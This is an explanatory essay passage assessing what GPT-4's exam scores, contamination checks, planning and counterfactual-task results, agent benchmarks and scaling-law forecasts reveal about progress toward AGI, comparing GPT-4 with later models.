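So GPT-4 did about as well as a typical new lawyer, with better multiple-choice answers and worse essays. That is far less than "top 10 percent" suggests, and it doesn't support the conclusion that GPT-4 outclassed most lawyers, even on the exam. The correction doesn't affect whether GPT-4 passed. Pass marks range from 260 to 272, according to Fast Company Middle East, so GPT-4 would have passed in every state that uses the exam, and GPT-3.5 would have failed in all of them. Most of the improvement between the models also remains. GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5, a gain of nearly two and a half standard deviations on Martínez's curve, from about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 62nd. For someone who already knew ChatGPT,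 that gain is the most important result.

The essay marks are less reliable than the rest. The graders were lawyers, but they had no official rubric and reported no training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's essays with Maryland sample answers whose own marks are unknown, and at first they knew which essays were the model's. The multiple-choice result is solid, because when Martínez reran that part 50 times, GPT-4 averaged 75.6 percent correct, against 75.7 percent in the original test.

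He also found that GPT-4 got 70.9 percent of the questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5 percent when the prompt included worked examples and instructions about the format. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles, so GPT-4's percentile depends partly on the skill of the person writing the prompt.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

A model can answer an exam question correctly by remembering it. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published on AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that OpenAI might have tested GPT-4 on its training data. Their best evidence came from Codeforces, a programming contest site, because its problems are dated and GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He had found that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems he tried from before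 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 produced a link to the contest it came from, although the model had no internet access.

Memorization did not inflate GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392, because OpenAI tested the model on recent contests. But most of the other exams were publicly available, and Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date.

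OpenAI checked for exam questions in GPT-4's pre-training data by matching text. It removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched the data for them. Narayanan and Kapoor called this superficial because it would miss a copy of a question with different names and numbers. OpenAI acknowledged that the method could miss slightly altered questions and could also flag questions wrongly.

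OpenAI checked whether the exam questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data. It flagged none of the bar exam questions, 39 percent of the LSAT questions and 35 percent of those in GRE Quantitative. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64 percent of the flagged questions right and 84 percent of the rest, the opposite of what memorisation should produce. OpenAI reported the lower of the scores with and without the flagged questions, so it gave GPT-4's LSAT score as 163 rather than 169. Across all the exams, removing the flagged questions raised the score about as often as it lowered it, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall.

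Comparing GPT-4's scores on questions flagged as appearing in the training data with its scores on unflagged questions gives fairly good evidence about exact copies but weak evidence about near-copies. If the training data contained reworded versions of many questions, both groups would have benefited, and the comparison would not show it. For GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, OpenAI deliberately included part of the benchmark's practice material in the training data, and it advised readers to treat GPT-4's score of 92 percent as partly the result of specific preparation.

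Narayanan and Kapoor thought the bar exam was probably an exception to the concern that GPT-4 had trained on its test questions, because they inferred that OpenAI's collaborators had written new ones. But according to Martínez, the multiple-choice questions were official ones that the bar examiners had already released, and he could buy them from a reseller. Even so, OpenAI found no overlap between the questions and GPT-4's training data, which makes outright memorisation unlikely.

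Narayanan and Kapoor also made a broader argument that searching the training data can't settle. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's daily work, so a model trained on thousands of them can answer a new one with shallower reasoning than a person needs. As a sign of this, they cited a business-school question that ChatGPT got wrong after the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell altered it in ways that wouldn't trouble a person. A reader reported that GPT-4 answered the altered question correctly every time, which hints at real improvement, though this is only one question.

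### Exams set by other people

An exam written after the training data ended is a much better safeguard against recall. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) used a second-year undergraduate algorithms exam from February 2023 at the University of Tübingen. They copied GPT-3.5's answers by hand onto an exam sheet, which teaching assistants marked along with those of about 200 students, without knowing that a model had produced the answers. GPT-3.5 got 20.5 points out of 40, where 20 was a pass. GPT-4 later got 24 points on the same questions, though the marking was not blind. The students had averaged 23.9.

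The models did badly on different exercises from the students. Students tended to struggle with an exercise on dynamic programming, a technique for solving a problem by solving smaller ones, but GPT-3.5 answered it very well. GPT-3.5 did badly on exercises that asked for the steps of a standard algorithm, which were among the easiest for the students. GPT-4 improved on some of those but scored nothing on two of the ten exercises. Bordt and von Luxburg warned that a pass does not show that a model understands the material as a passing student would, because the web is full of similar exercises with solutions.

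Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, tested GPT-4 on a much harder exam, JEE Advanced, which selects students for India's leading engineering institutes. To compare GPT-4 with human candidates, they used the exam held on 4 June 2023, which GPT-4 can't have seen in training. They left out the 37 questions with pictures. For the other 65, they sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one. If a question could have several correct options, they kept an option only if enough of the sampled answers included it. The exam deducts marks for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 got 49 marks out of 229, which they scaled up to 77 out of 360 by assuming the picture questions were equally hard.

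Candidates needed about 70 of the 360 marks to reach the top 20 percent and about 97 to reach the top 10 percent, so Arora and colleagues placed GPT-4 between the 80th and 90th percentiles. This placing is fragile because 70 marks corresponds to 44.5 on the questions GPT-4 attempted, and GPT-4 scored only 4.5 marks more than that. One more wrong answer on a question with several correct options could have lowered its score by six marks. GPT-4 ranked this high with only 21 percent of the marks because most human candidates scored even lower.

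JEE Advanced is more informative about contamination. With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4 scored about 34 percent on the 2023 paper and about 40 percent on the earlier papers in the collection, while random answers would have scored about 10 percent. This drop was small, whereas on Codeforces GPT-4 had solved every old problem and none of the new ones. Arora and colleagues also noted that some of the older JEE papers were easier anyway. Recall therefore can't account for most of GPT-4's score on the exam. But GPT-4 often reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. In a random sample of 100 problems from all years, it answered 27 correctly, and its explanation was also correct for only 20 of those.

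Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had bet Matthew Barnett that AI would not get As on his exams. ChatGPT had got a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, and Caplan thought at least 95 percent of new technologies fail to live up to their promises. Barnett had bet against rapid progress the previous spring but now took the opposite side. Caplan's *AI Bet!* set out the terms in January 2023. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give an AI of Barnett's choice his six most recent midterms and mark them as he would a student's. If it gets an A on at least five, Barnett wins $500. Otherwise, Caplan wins $500.

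About three months later, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100, which would have placed it fourth in the class. A score of 60 was enough for an A. He had expected something like a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He didn't concede the bet, but he now put his chance of winning it at 10 to 15 percent.

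The bet had equal stakes, so Caplan presumably first thought he would probably win. Even if he had given himself only a 50 percent chance, the odds that he would lose rose from 1 to 1 to between about 6 to 1 and 9 to 1. By Bayes' rule, he treated one exam as evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least six. That is a large update, but it was about whether an AI would get A's from him within six years, which requires much less than AGI.

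Caplan had wondered whether GPT-4's training data included his blog post, which contained the answers. To check, he gave GPT-4 a midterm from a new course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, posted in April 2023, he reported that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class.

Caplan did not mark either exam blind. Barnett marked the first exam himself in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave it a narrow A, but he wasn't yet sure that existing AI could win the bet. Readers of Caplan's blog, Bet On It, complained that the grading of the second exam was arbitrary and that some questions mainly tested what Caplan himself thinks. These complaints have some merit. On the first exam, GPT-4 got full marks for stating what two authors on the reading list had argued, but 3 out of 10 for working out what licensing would do to mechanics' wages. But it got 17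 out of 20 for an analysis of inflation and the minimum wage.

One of those two authors, Steven Landsburg, tested GPT-4 on questions from recent finals in his second-year economics course at the University of Rochester. It scored 4 out of 90 in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, where the older ChatGPT had scored zero. Within weeks of each other, one professor had given GPT-4 an A in undergraduate economics and another had given it nearly zero. Either result alone would have given readers a badly mistaken idea of how well GPT-4 could do economics.

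### From passing an exam to doing a job

No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* points out that a score means nothing until someone draws an inference from it. Those inferences are usually about people. For example, many countries require learner drivers to pass a written test on the rules of the road. The result is useful because the examiners can assume that the candidate recognises a pedestrian and can learn to use the brake. A program with full marks would know the rules, but nobody would conclude from its score that it could drive.

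Someone who passes the bar exam can normally also follow a case for months, ask a client for missing facts, and notice when a question is beyond them. Examiners have little reason to test these abilities, because nearly all candidates have them to some degree and the results would barely distinguish between candidates. In a language model, these abilities have to be tested directly. Narayanan and Kapoor, following the linguist Emily Bender, call this a problem of construct validity, which is the question of whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Among people, exam scores correlate with good work partly because the same study and ability produce both. A model trained on an enormous amount of text can get the score in a different way, in which case the correlation among people is not evidence that the model would do good work.

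Martínez considers the bar exam a poor guide to legal work even for people, because it covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions are nothing like lawyers' daily work. It is also a closed-book exam, but GPT-4 in effect took it open-book, because it had absorbed so much of the relevant text in training. Narayanan and Kapoor add that such exams overemphasize subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. They would have preferred studies of how well professionals do their real tasks with the model's help.

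These objections are much weaker when the comparison is between two models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar training and took the same exams, so recall of exact questions doesn't seem enough to explain a large gap between their scores. Some of the improvement also carried over to ordinary use. OpenAI took 5,214 requests that users had sent to its systems and asked people which model's answer the user would have wanted, without telling them which was which. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 percent of the requests, where 50 percent would have meant no difference. That is a clear gain, but smaller than a jump from failing the bar exam to passing it comfortably might suggest.

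An exam pass is strong evidence about when AGI will arrive only if it predicts more than success on other exams. Models that pass would have to become able to do most of the corresponding work within a few years, and more reliably than models that fail. Without such a link, a pass is about equally likely whether AGI arrives early or late. Even Marcus had expected GPT-4 to solve many items from older tests. Results on new exams are stronger evidence against the narrower view that these models only retrieve what they have read, and someone who held that view in March 2023 had good reason to revise it.

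Later writing on benchmarks offers little support for the idea that exam scores predict performance at work. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, argues that most standard tests of language models don't measure abilities that many people use, since very few people want a model to solve competition mathematics or answer the kind of science question found in MMLU. He also cites Kapoor and colleagues, who argue in a review of AI in law that the abilities that would matter most in legal work are the hardest to measure. Exam scores could still predict performance at work, because a test can predict performance on tasks it doesn't resemble. To establish that they do, researchers would need to give models with different exam scores the same weeks of legal or engineering work and have experienced people judge the results.

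## What GPT-4 still could not do

Exams cover only part of what an AGI would have to do. OpenAI itself warned that GPT-4 invented facts, made simple reasoning errors and sometimes accepted obviously false statements from users. It also reported that the model had a limited context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once, and that it didn't learn from experience, so a correction in one conversation didn't carry over to the next.

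Scaling sceptics took failures like these as signs of a fault in the approach. They could also be gaps that more training, better tools or more time to work through a problem would close. In March 2023, most of the failures fitted both explanations. Newer models have since taken several of the same tests, or harder versions of them, and the results show which explanation held up better on each.

OpenAI's own figures on invented facts already gave the second reading some support. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, which were designed to trip models up, but it still gave statistically likely but wrong answers. Asked about an American guitarist and rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor, GPT-4 chose Presley, though the right answer was Perkins.

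GPT-4 could also be confidently wrong and fail to double-check its work. Some of the overconfidence came from tuning. Before tuning, the model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer generally matched its chance of being right, but afterwards the match was much worse. Learning to predict text therefore did not make that part of the overconfidence inevitable. The inability to learn from experience, however, would remain in a larger model that was trained once and then left fixed.

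### Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

The most favourable early assessment of GPT-4 came from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* later in March 2023. They tested an early, text-only version on tasks ranging from programming, mathematics, law and medicine to questions about what a character in a story believes. They asked it for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square to support the laptop.

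*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* emphasized the breadth of GPT-4's abilities more than any one answer. GPT-4 could combine skills from different fields without special training, and the paper described its performance as close to a person's on many of the tasks. The paper concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI. This is a much weaker claim than saying it could do nearly all intellectual work.

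Bubeck and colleagues also recorded clear failures. When they asked for the value of expressions such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, with every number below 10, GPT-4 was right only 58 percent of the time. When they told it to write down the intermediate steps first, it got every such problem right, even with numbers up to 40. It also failed at a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving discs between pegs, and at writing a poem whose last sentence reversed the words of the first and still made sense. Writing such a poem requires thinking of the last sentence before settling on the first. Bubeck and colleagues blamed these failures on the model producing text one word at a time, with no chance to plan ahead or go back.

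The arithmetic result suggests that some failures came from answering too quickly, since the same model succeeded when it wrote out its steps. The failure on the poem was harder to explain this way, because writing out more steps doesn't help unless the model also detects a dead end and returns to an earlier choice.

The main criticism of *Sparks* was that outside researchers could not repeat its tests. The public version of GPT-4 differed from the one at Microsoft, and without the training data, readers could not check whether a task that looked new had appeared in it. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation. They also chose which examples to print. The paper is good evidence that GPT-4 could sometimes do the tasks it describes, but poor evidence of how often it succeeded.

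In one of the best-known demonstrations, the Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn by writing computer code, and it produced a recognisable one. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) later ran a more controlled test in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asking the public GPT-4 for code that drew 100 different objects. Human judges accepted 86 percent of the drawings. The share fell to 51 percent when the model had to draw the same objects upside down without using a ready-made command for turning a picture. GPT-4 often drew a house or a penguin the right way up anyway, and its inverted cakes and unicorns were hard to recognise.

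### Planning with blocks

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in AI research. Coloured blocks stand on a table or on each other, and the task is to list the moves that put them into a required arrangement. *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, states the rules in a few lines. The player can hold one block at a time, and can pick up a block or place another on it only if nothing is on top of it. A program checks every move, so a plan that merely sounds reasonable gets no credit.

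Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 problems that each required a plan for rearranging three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 (34 percent). They also gave 50 people the same rules, an example and one problem each. Of the 50, 39 (78 percent) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. The human sample was small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

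Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised the problems by giving the actions and conditions misleading names. "Pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", but the rules stayed the same. With no worked example, GPT-4 solved one of the 600 problems, down from 210. Even when the prompt demonstrated how to keep track of the blocks after every move, it solved only 54. Such changes don't affect ordinary planning software, because it uses only the rules. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from matching patterns rather than from reasoning. They didn't test people on the disguised version, which many would presumably also have found harder.

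In another experiment, the researchers took 50 ordinary problems that GPT-4 had failed and ran its plans through a program that pointed out errors and prompted it to try again. GPT-4 solved 41 of them within 15 rounds. With the same help, it solved only five of 50 disguised problems. The feedback helped GPT-4 much more when the words had their usual meanings.

The same group kept giving these 600 problems to new models. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) added results to the earlier ones, and the table shows how many problems each model solved with no worked example.

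| Model | Ordinary names (of 600) | Disguised names (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 213 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024) | 329 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | 587 | 317 |

For eighteen months after GPT-4's release, newer models of the same general kind improved on the ordinary problems but made almost no progress on the disguised ones. That changed with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to write a long private chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI did not publish the details, but Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was a modified GPT-4o with an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards lines of reasoning that lead to good answers. If they were right, the new method raised the score from 213 to 587 without a much larger underlying model.

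These researchers had argued for years that language models retrieve approximate answers and don't reason, but in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) they called o1 an approximate reasoner. They described such models as "significantly better–but still fallible" at proposing plans. On 110 larger problems, with six to 20 blocks, o1-preview solved about 24 percent. When they changed 100 problems so that no solution existed, o1-preview recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote complete but wrong plans for 54.

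The limit on length has since risen a lot. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight areas, based on an international competition for planning software. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked their plans. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, compared with 234 for the best specialised planning program, which had 30 minutes and one processor for each problem.

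Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, two years after GPT-4 and only four months before GPT-5, so ordinary progress over time is a poor explanation for the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Corrêa and colleagues thought the likely cause was GPT-5's specific training on problems that require reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers say they used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, solved 157, which makes that explanation more plausible.

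The sceptics were right that making the same kind of model larger would not be enough to solve planning, or at least that it wasn't enough at any size developers tried. But many of them also expected the remedy to be slow to arrive or to require explicit symbolic reasoning, as Marcus had in his predictions for GPT-4. The first large gain took eighteen months, and the models that now rival planning software still work by producing text. Someone who in March 2023 expected AGI to come late because language models couldn't plan has since lost much of that reason, though they could not have known that then.

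### Familiar tasks with altered rules

The disguised blocks problem had new names but the same rules. Wu and colleagues did roughly the reverse in their 11 tasks. They took things GPT-4 did well and changed one assumption, so that the general procedure still worked but a remembered answer would be wrong. In base 9, for example, 27 + 62 makes 100, not 89. Anyone who understands carrying can work that out, although it may take longer.

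The table shows six of the tasks. In every case the prompt told the model to think step by step.

| Task | What changed | GPT-4, usual version | GPT-4, altered version | GPT-3.5, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 10% |
| Predicting what a Python program prints | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 11% |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 42% |
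| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 49% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One of the matching rules is reversed | 100% | 61% | 7% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64% | 45% | 22% |

Guessing would score 50 percent on the chess task, so GPT-4 could barely do the altered version. On most of the other tasks, it did much better than chance but much worse than on the familiar version. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the new rule. GPT-4 correctly named the next number in base 9 for 90 percent of the numbers they gave it, so misunderstanding the instruction explains only a small part of its errors.

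GPT-4 also did better when the altered version of a task was more common. It added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to the usual base 10. One would expect this if the model relied partly on having seen similar sums. A person who had learned the general method would probably find base 9 no harder than base 8. But the study includes no human scores, and its claim that people could adapt if they had enough time is a hypothesis, supported by other research on human reasoning.

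The last two columns of the table give the most useful comparison for estimating when AGI will arrive. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on most of the altered tasks, where it should have gained little if it had improved only by remembering more. Wu and colleagues found more generally that models with better scores on the usual versions also tended to do better on the altered ones, and they said that the same model can both reason and recite. This is a reason to take GPT-4's gains on ordinary tests seriously, though they should count for less than their size suggests.

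Wu and colleagues also tried adding worked examples of base 9 addition to the prompt. GPT-4 got 48 percent of the sums right with one example, 80 percent with four and 88 percent with 16. Much of the failure therefore came from too little practice, which a few examples could remedy without any change to the model. However, going from four examples to 16 added only eight percentage points, and GPT-4 still made far more mistakes than in base 10. The researchers doubted that more examples alone would remove the difference.

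The disguised planning problems give the closest comparison for newer models. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in their 360 problems with random strings. The number of problems GPT-5 solved fell from 205 to 152 (26 percent), Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 245 to 231 (6 percent), and GPT-4.1's fell from 20 to none. Performance still depends on familiar wording, but only slightly in the best model.

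Some of that improvement could come from a better kind of recognition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often worked out which well-known puzzle lay behind the random names from the structure of the rules alone. It did this consistently in four of the eight areas. Recognition can't explain its results in the other four, where it never identified the puzzle but still solved 134 disguised problems, compared with 141 ordinary ones.

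### Assistant tasks, software repairs and grid puzzles

GAIA tests AI assistants with questions that are tedious for people but not intellectually deep. *AIOS* (2024), which describes software for running AI agents, lists 466 questions in three levels of difficulty. The easiest take up to about five steps and little use of tools. The hardest take many steps and several tools, such as a web browser and programs for reading spreadsheets or audio. One question in *GAIA* (2023) asks for the city where certain Vietnamese specimens mentioned in a 2010 paper ended up. The assistant has to find the paper, trace where the specimens went, and reply with only the city's name.

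*MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports results on a set of questions where people scored 91 percent and GPT-4 on its own scored 4 percent. With plug-ins such as web search, which a person selected for each question, GPT-4 scored 14.6 percent, answering 30 percent of the easiest questions correctly and none of the hardest. People's scores fell only from 94 percent on the easiest questions to 87 percent on the hardest.

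GPT-4 without a browser unsurprisingly failed at questions about the contents of the web. The score with plug-ins is more informative, because GPT-4 then had tools and still failed at most tasks of more than a few steps. A sceptic could attribute those failures to poor planning, but they could equally be due to training, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to answer messages and had given it little practice in operating other software over many steps.

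By 2025 models scored far higher on GAIA, though still clearly below people. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many models through the same tests, reports 64.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 62.8 percent for GPT-5. These scores are for 165 public GAIA questions, whereas the GPT-4 results came from the private part of the test, so some answers may have leaked to the newer models.

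In the same project, GPT-4.1 answered about 50 percent of the GAIA questions correctly with either of two programs that let a model search the web and use other tools. That is more than three times GPT-4's score with plug-ins, though GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of the 360 planning problems. On GAIA, better tools and ordinary improvements in training seem to have closed about half of the gap to people before any special training in reasoning, which fits the second reading of GPT-4's failure.

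SWE-bench tests a kind of work that companies pay for. Each of its 2,294 tasks comes from a real problem report for a public Python project, and the model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. In the first results, from October 2023, GPT-4 solved 1.7 percent of the tasks, even when the researchers told it which files to change. It could write a short function from a description, as its HumanEval score showed, but it could rarely repair a large program written by other people.

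Two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI were both reporting scores above 70 percent on a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human programmers had checked. GPT-4 had to produce its repair in a single attempt, while the newer models could search the files, run the code and correct their mistakes. The original repairs are also public, so later models may have seen some of them in training. The rise is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but it doesn't show how much came from scale, reasoning training or the chance to try again.

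ARC-AGI-1 separates these causes better. François Chollet, an AI researcher who doubted that scale alone would lead to general intelligence, designed it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can solve most puzzles without preparation. Factual knowledge doesn't help, and each puzzle has its own rule.

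According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, GPT-3 scored zero in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024, despite four years of larger models and better tuning. In December 2024 the foundation reported that o3, the successor to o1, had scored 76 percent within its cost limit and 88 percent when OpenAI let the model use far more computation on each puzzle. OpenAI had trained that version on most of the public practice puzzles, so the format was not new to it. Even so, the large gain came only with the new method.

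ARC-AGI-1 supports the sceptics' diagnosis more strongly than the other tests do, because a large increase in scale had so little effect. But it also counts against the forecast that many people drew from that diagnosis, because developers found the missing ingredient less than two years after GPT-4's release and added it to language models instead of replacing them.

### Failures that persist

Some models from 2026 still fail the planning test that GPT-4 failed. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave several of them disguised Blocksworld problems to solve without planning software. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 33 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 percent. On a disguised problem about delivering packages, GPT-5.4 scored 7 percent and Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.5 percent. GPT-5.4 solved all of the problems when it could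 translate them into a formal language and pass them to a planning program.

GPT-5.4's low scores are hard to interpret. They come from three runs of 50 problems, marked by another language model whose scores for the same answers varied by about seven percentage points between markings. The smaller and older GPT-5-mini also averaged 77 percent across the four planning tests, while GPT-5.4 averaged 28. Since models of the same general type can do these tasks almost perfectly, the failure looks specific to GPT-5.4 or to how it was set up, and it isn't good evidence of a barrier for language models in general.

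Other weaknesses appear in more than one model. La Malfa and colleagues tested models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, using very long corridors that require keeping count over many similar moves. GPT-5 solved 34 percent of these puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash solved 76 percent. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 ordinary Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for the best planning program. The gap was wider on problems about planetary rovers that have to collect samples and send back data, where Gemini solved 16, compared with 34.

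Planning programs also keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest possible plan, and some can guarantee that an answer is correct. A language model can't, so someone has to check its plans. It also costs far more to run, because it uses a large cluster of specialised chips to solve a problem that a planning program can often solve in a few seconds on a single processor.

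## How much of GPT-4's performance followed from smaller models

OpenAI predicted two of GPT-4's results before its training finished, by training much smaller models and extending the trend. Outside forecasters tried to do the same with public data. The better such predictions work, the less GPT-4's scores should have surprised someone who knew the earlier models and how much compute GPT-4 used. But hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew the compute, so an outsider could misjudge either how much OpenAI would use or how well a model trained with that much would perform.

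### OpenAI's two advance predictions

A developer can try many settings on a small model, but a training run the size of GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat. OpenAI therefore put much of its effort into training methods that behave predictably as models grow, so that it could estimate the large model's performance from small runs.

One of OpenAI's predictions was of GPT-4's final loss, or prediction error, on internal code kept out of the training data. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and measured their loss on this code. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to these losses, where C is training compute, and then inserted GPT-4's compute to predict its loss. It did this shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss almost exactly matched the prediction.

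Loss changes so slowly with compute that extending the curve ten-thousandfold is less risky than it sounds. If the exponent b were −0.05, using 10,000 times as much compute would divide the reducible part of the loss by only about 1.6. The prediction was still a real test, because the trend could have flattened but didn't. OpenAI published neither the fitted constants nor a margin of error, so outsiders could not check the prediction or reuse it.

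OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the automatic checks. OpenAI used the formula

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants estimated from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The left side is zero if every attempt succeeds, and it grows as the pass rates fall.

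Suppose a small model solves one problem on 50 percent of its attempts and another on 10 percent. The natural logarithms of these pass rates are −0.69 and −2.30, so the left side is 1.50, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 22 percent. If k were 0.1, a thousand times more compute would halve the 1.50 to 0.75 and raise the typical pass rate to 47 percent.

Using the logarithm of the success rate makes improvement measurable even when a model rarely succeeds. A model that goes from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 still has an ordinary score near zero, but the logarithm rises as much as it would from 10 percent to 100 percent.

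The method can't use problems that the small models never solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where its prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI supposed that the same formula holds for the hardest problems too, but couldn't test this. Those problems matter most for forecasting AGI, because forecasters want to know when models will start to do things that current ones can't do at all.

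Extending the trend from smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than its predecessors on a task called Hindsight Neglect. The model reads about a gamble and has to say whether taking it was a good decision given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the decision by its outcome. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. GPT-4 reversed the decline, and OpenAI cited the task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

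OpenAI's report contains no advance prediction for MMLU, the bar exam or any other exam. The two successful predictions it published show that loss and performance on short programming problems followed a smooth trend. Outsiders had to work out whether the exam scores did too.

### McAleese's forecast of the MMLU score

In February 2023, a month before the release, Stephen McAleese published *GPT-4 Predictions* on LessWrong. He estimated GPT-4's training compute, predicted its loss from that estimate, and then predicted its MMLU score from the loss.

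He estimated the compute by multiplying the number of processors OpenAI might have by their speed and the length of the training run. He allowed for 2,000 to 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips and a run of one to six months. His median estimate was 5.6 × 10^24 operations, about 18 times GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23.

For the loss, he used a scaling law that DeepMind had published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. DeepMind had found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion, using the same compute and about four times as much data. The law is

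L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. McAleese assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.87. The same formula gives about 2.00 for GPT-3.

Finally, he plotted the MMLU scores of five earlier models against their calculated losses, fitted a straight line to the points, and read off the score at a loss of 1.87.

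| | McAleese's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.6 × 10^24 operations | about 2.1 × 10^25 (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| MMLU | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 tokens, or 32,768 in a second version |

The post now gives 78.9 percent for MMLU, while McAleese's review of the post after GPT-4's release gives 79.4 percent. McAleese expected GPT-4 to handle only text because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly said it would.

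In his review, McAleese divided the seven-point miss by the true score, got an error of about 8 percent, and called the prediction fairly accurate. A reader thought he should have compared mistakes. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6 percent of the questions wrong and it got 13.6 percent wrong, so he had predicted about 50 percent more mistakes than it made:

20.6 / 13.6 ≈ 1.51

McAleese answered that students who score 91 and 99 percent both get an A. The reader replied that if only 99 percent of the world's commercial flights were safe, a couple of dozen planes would crash every hour.

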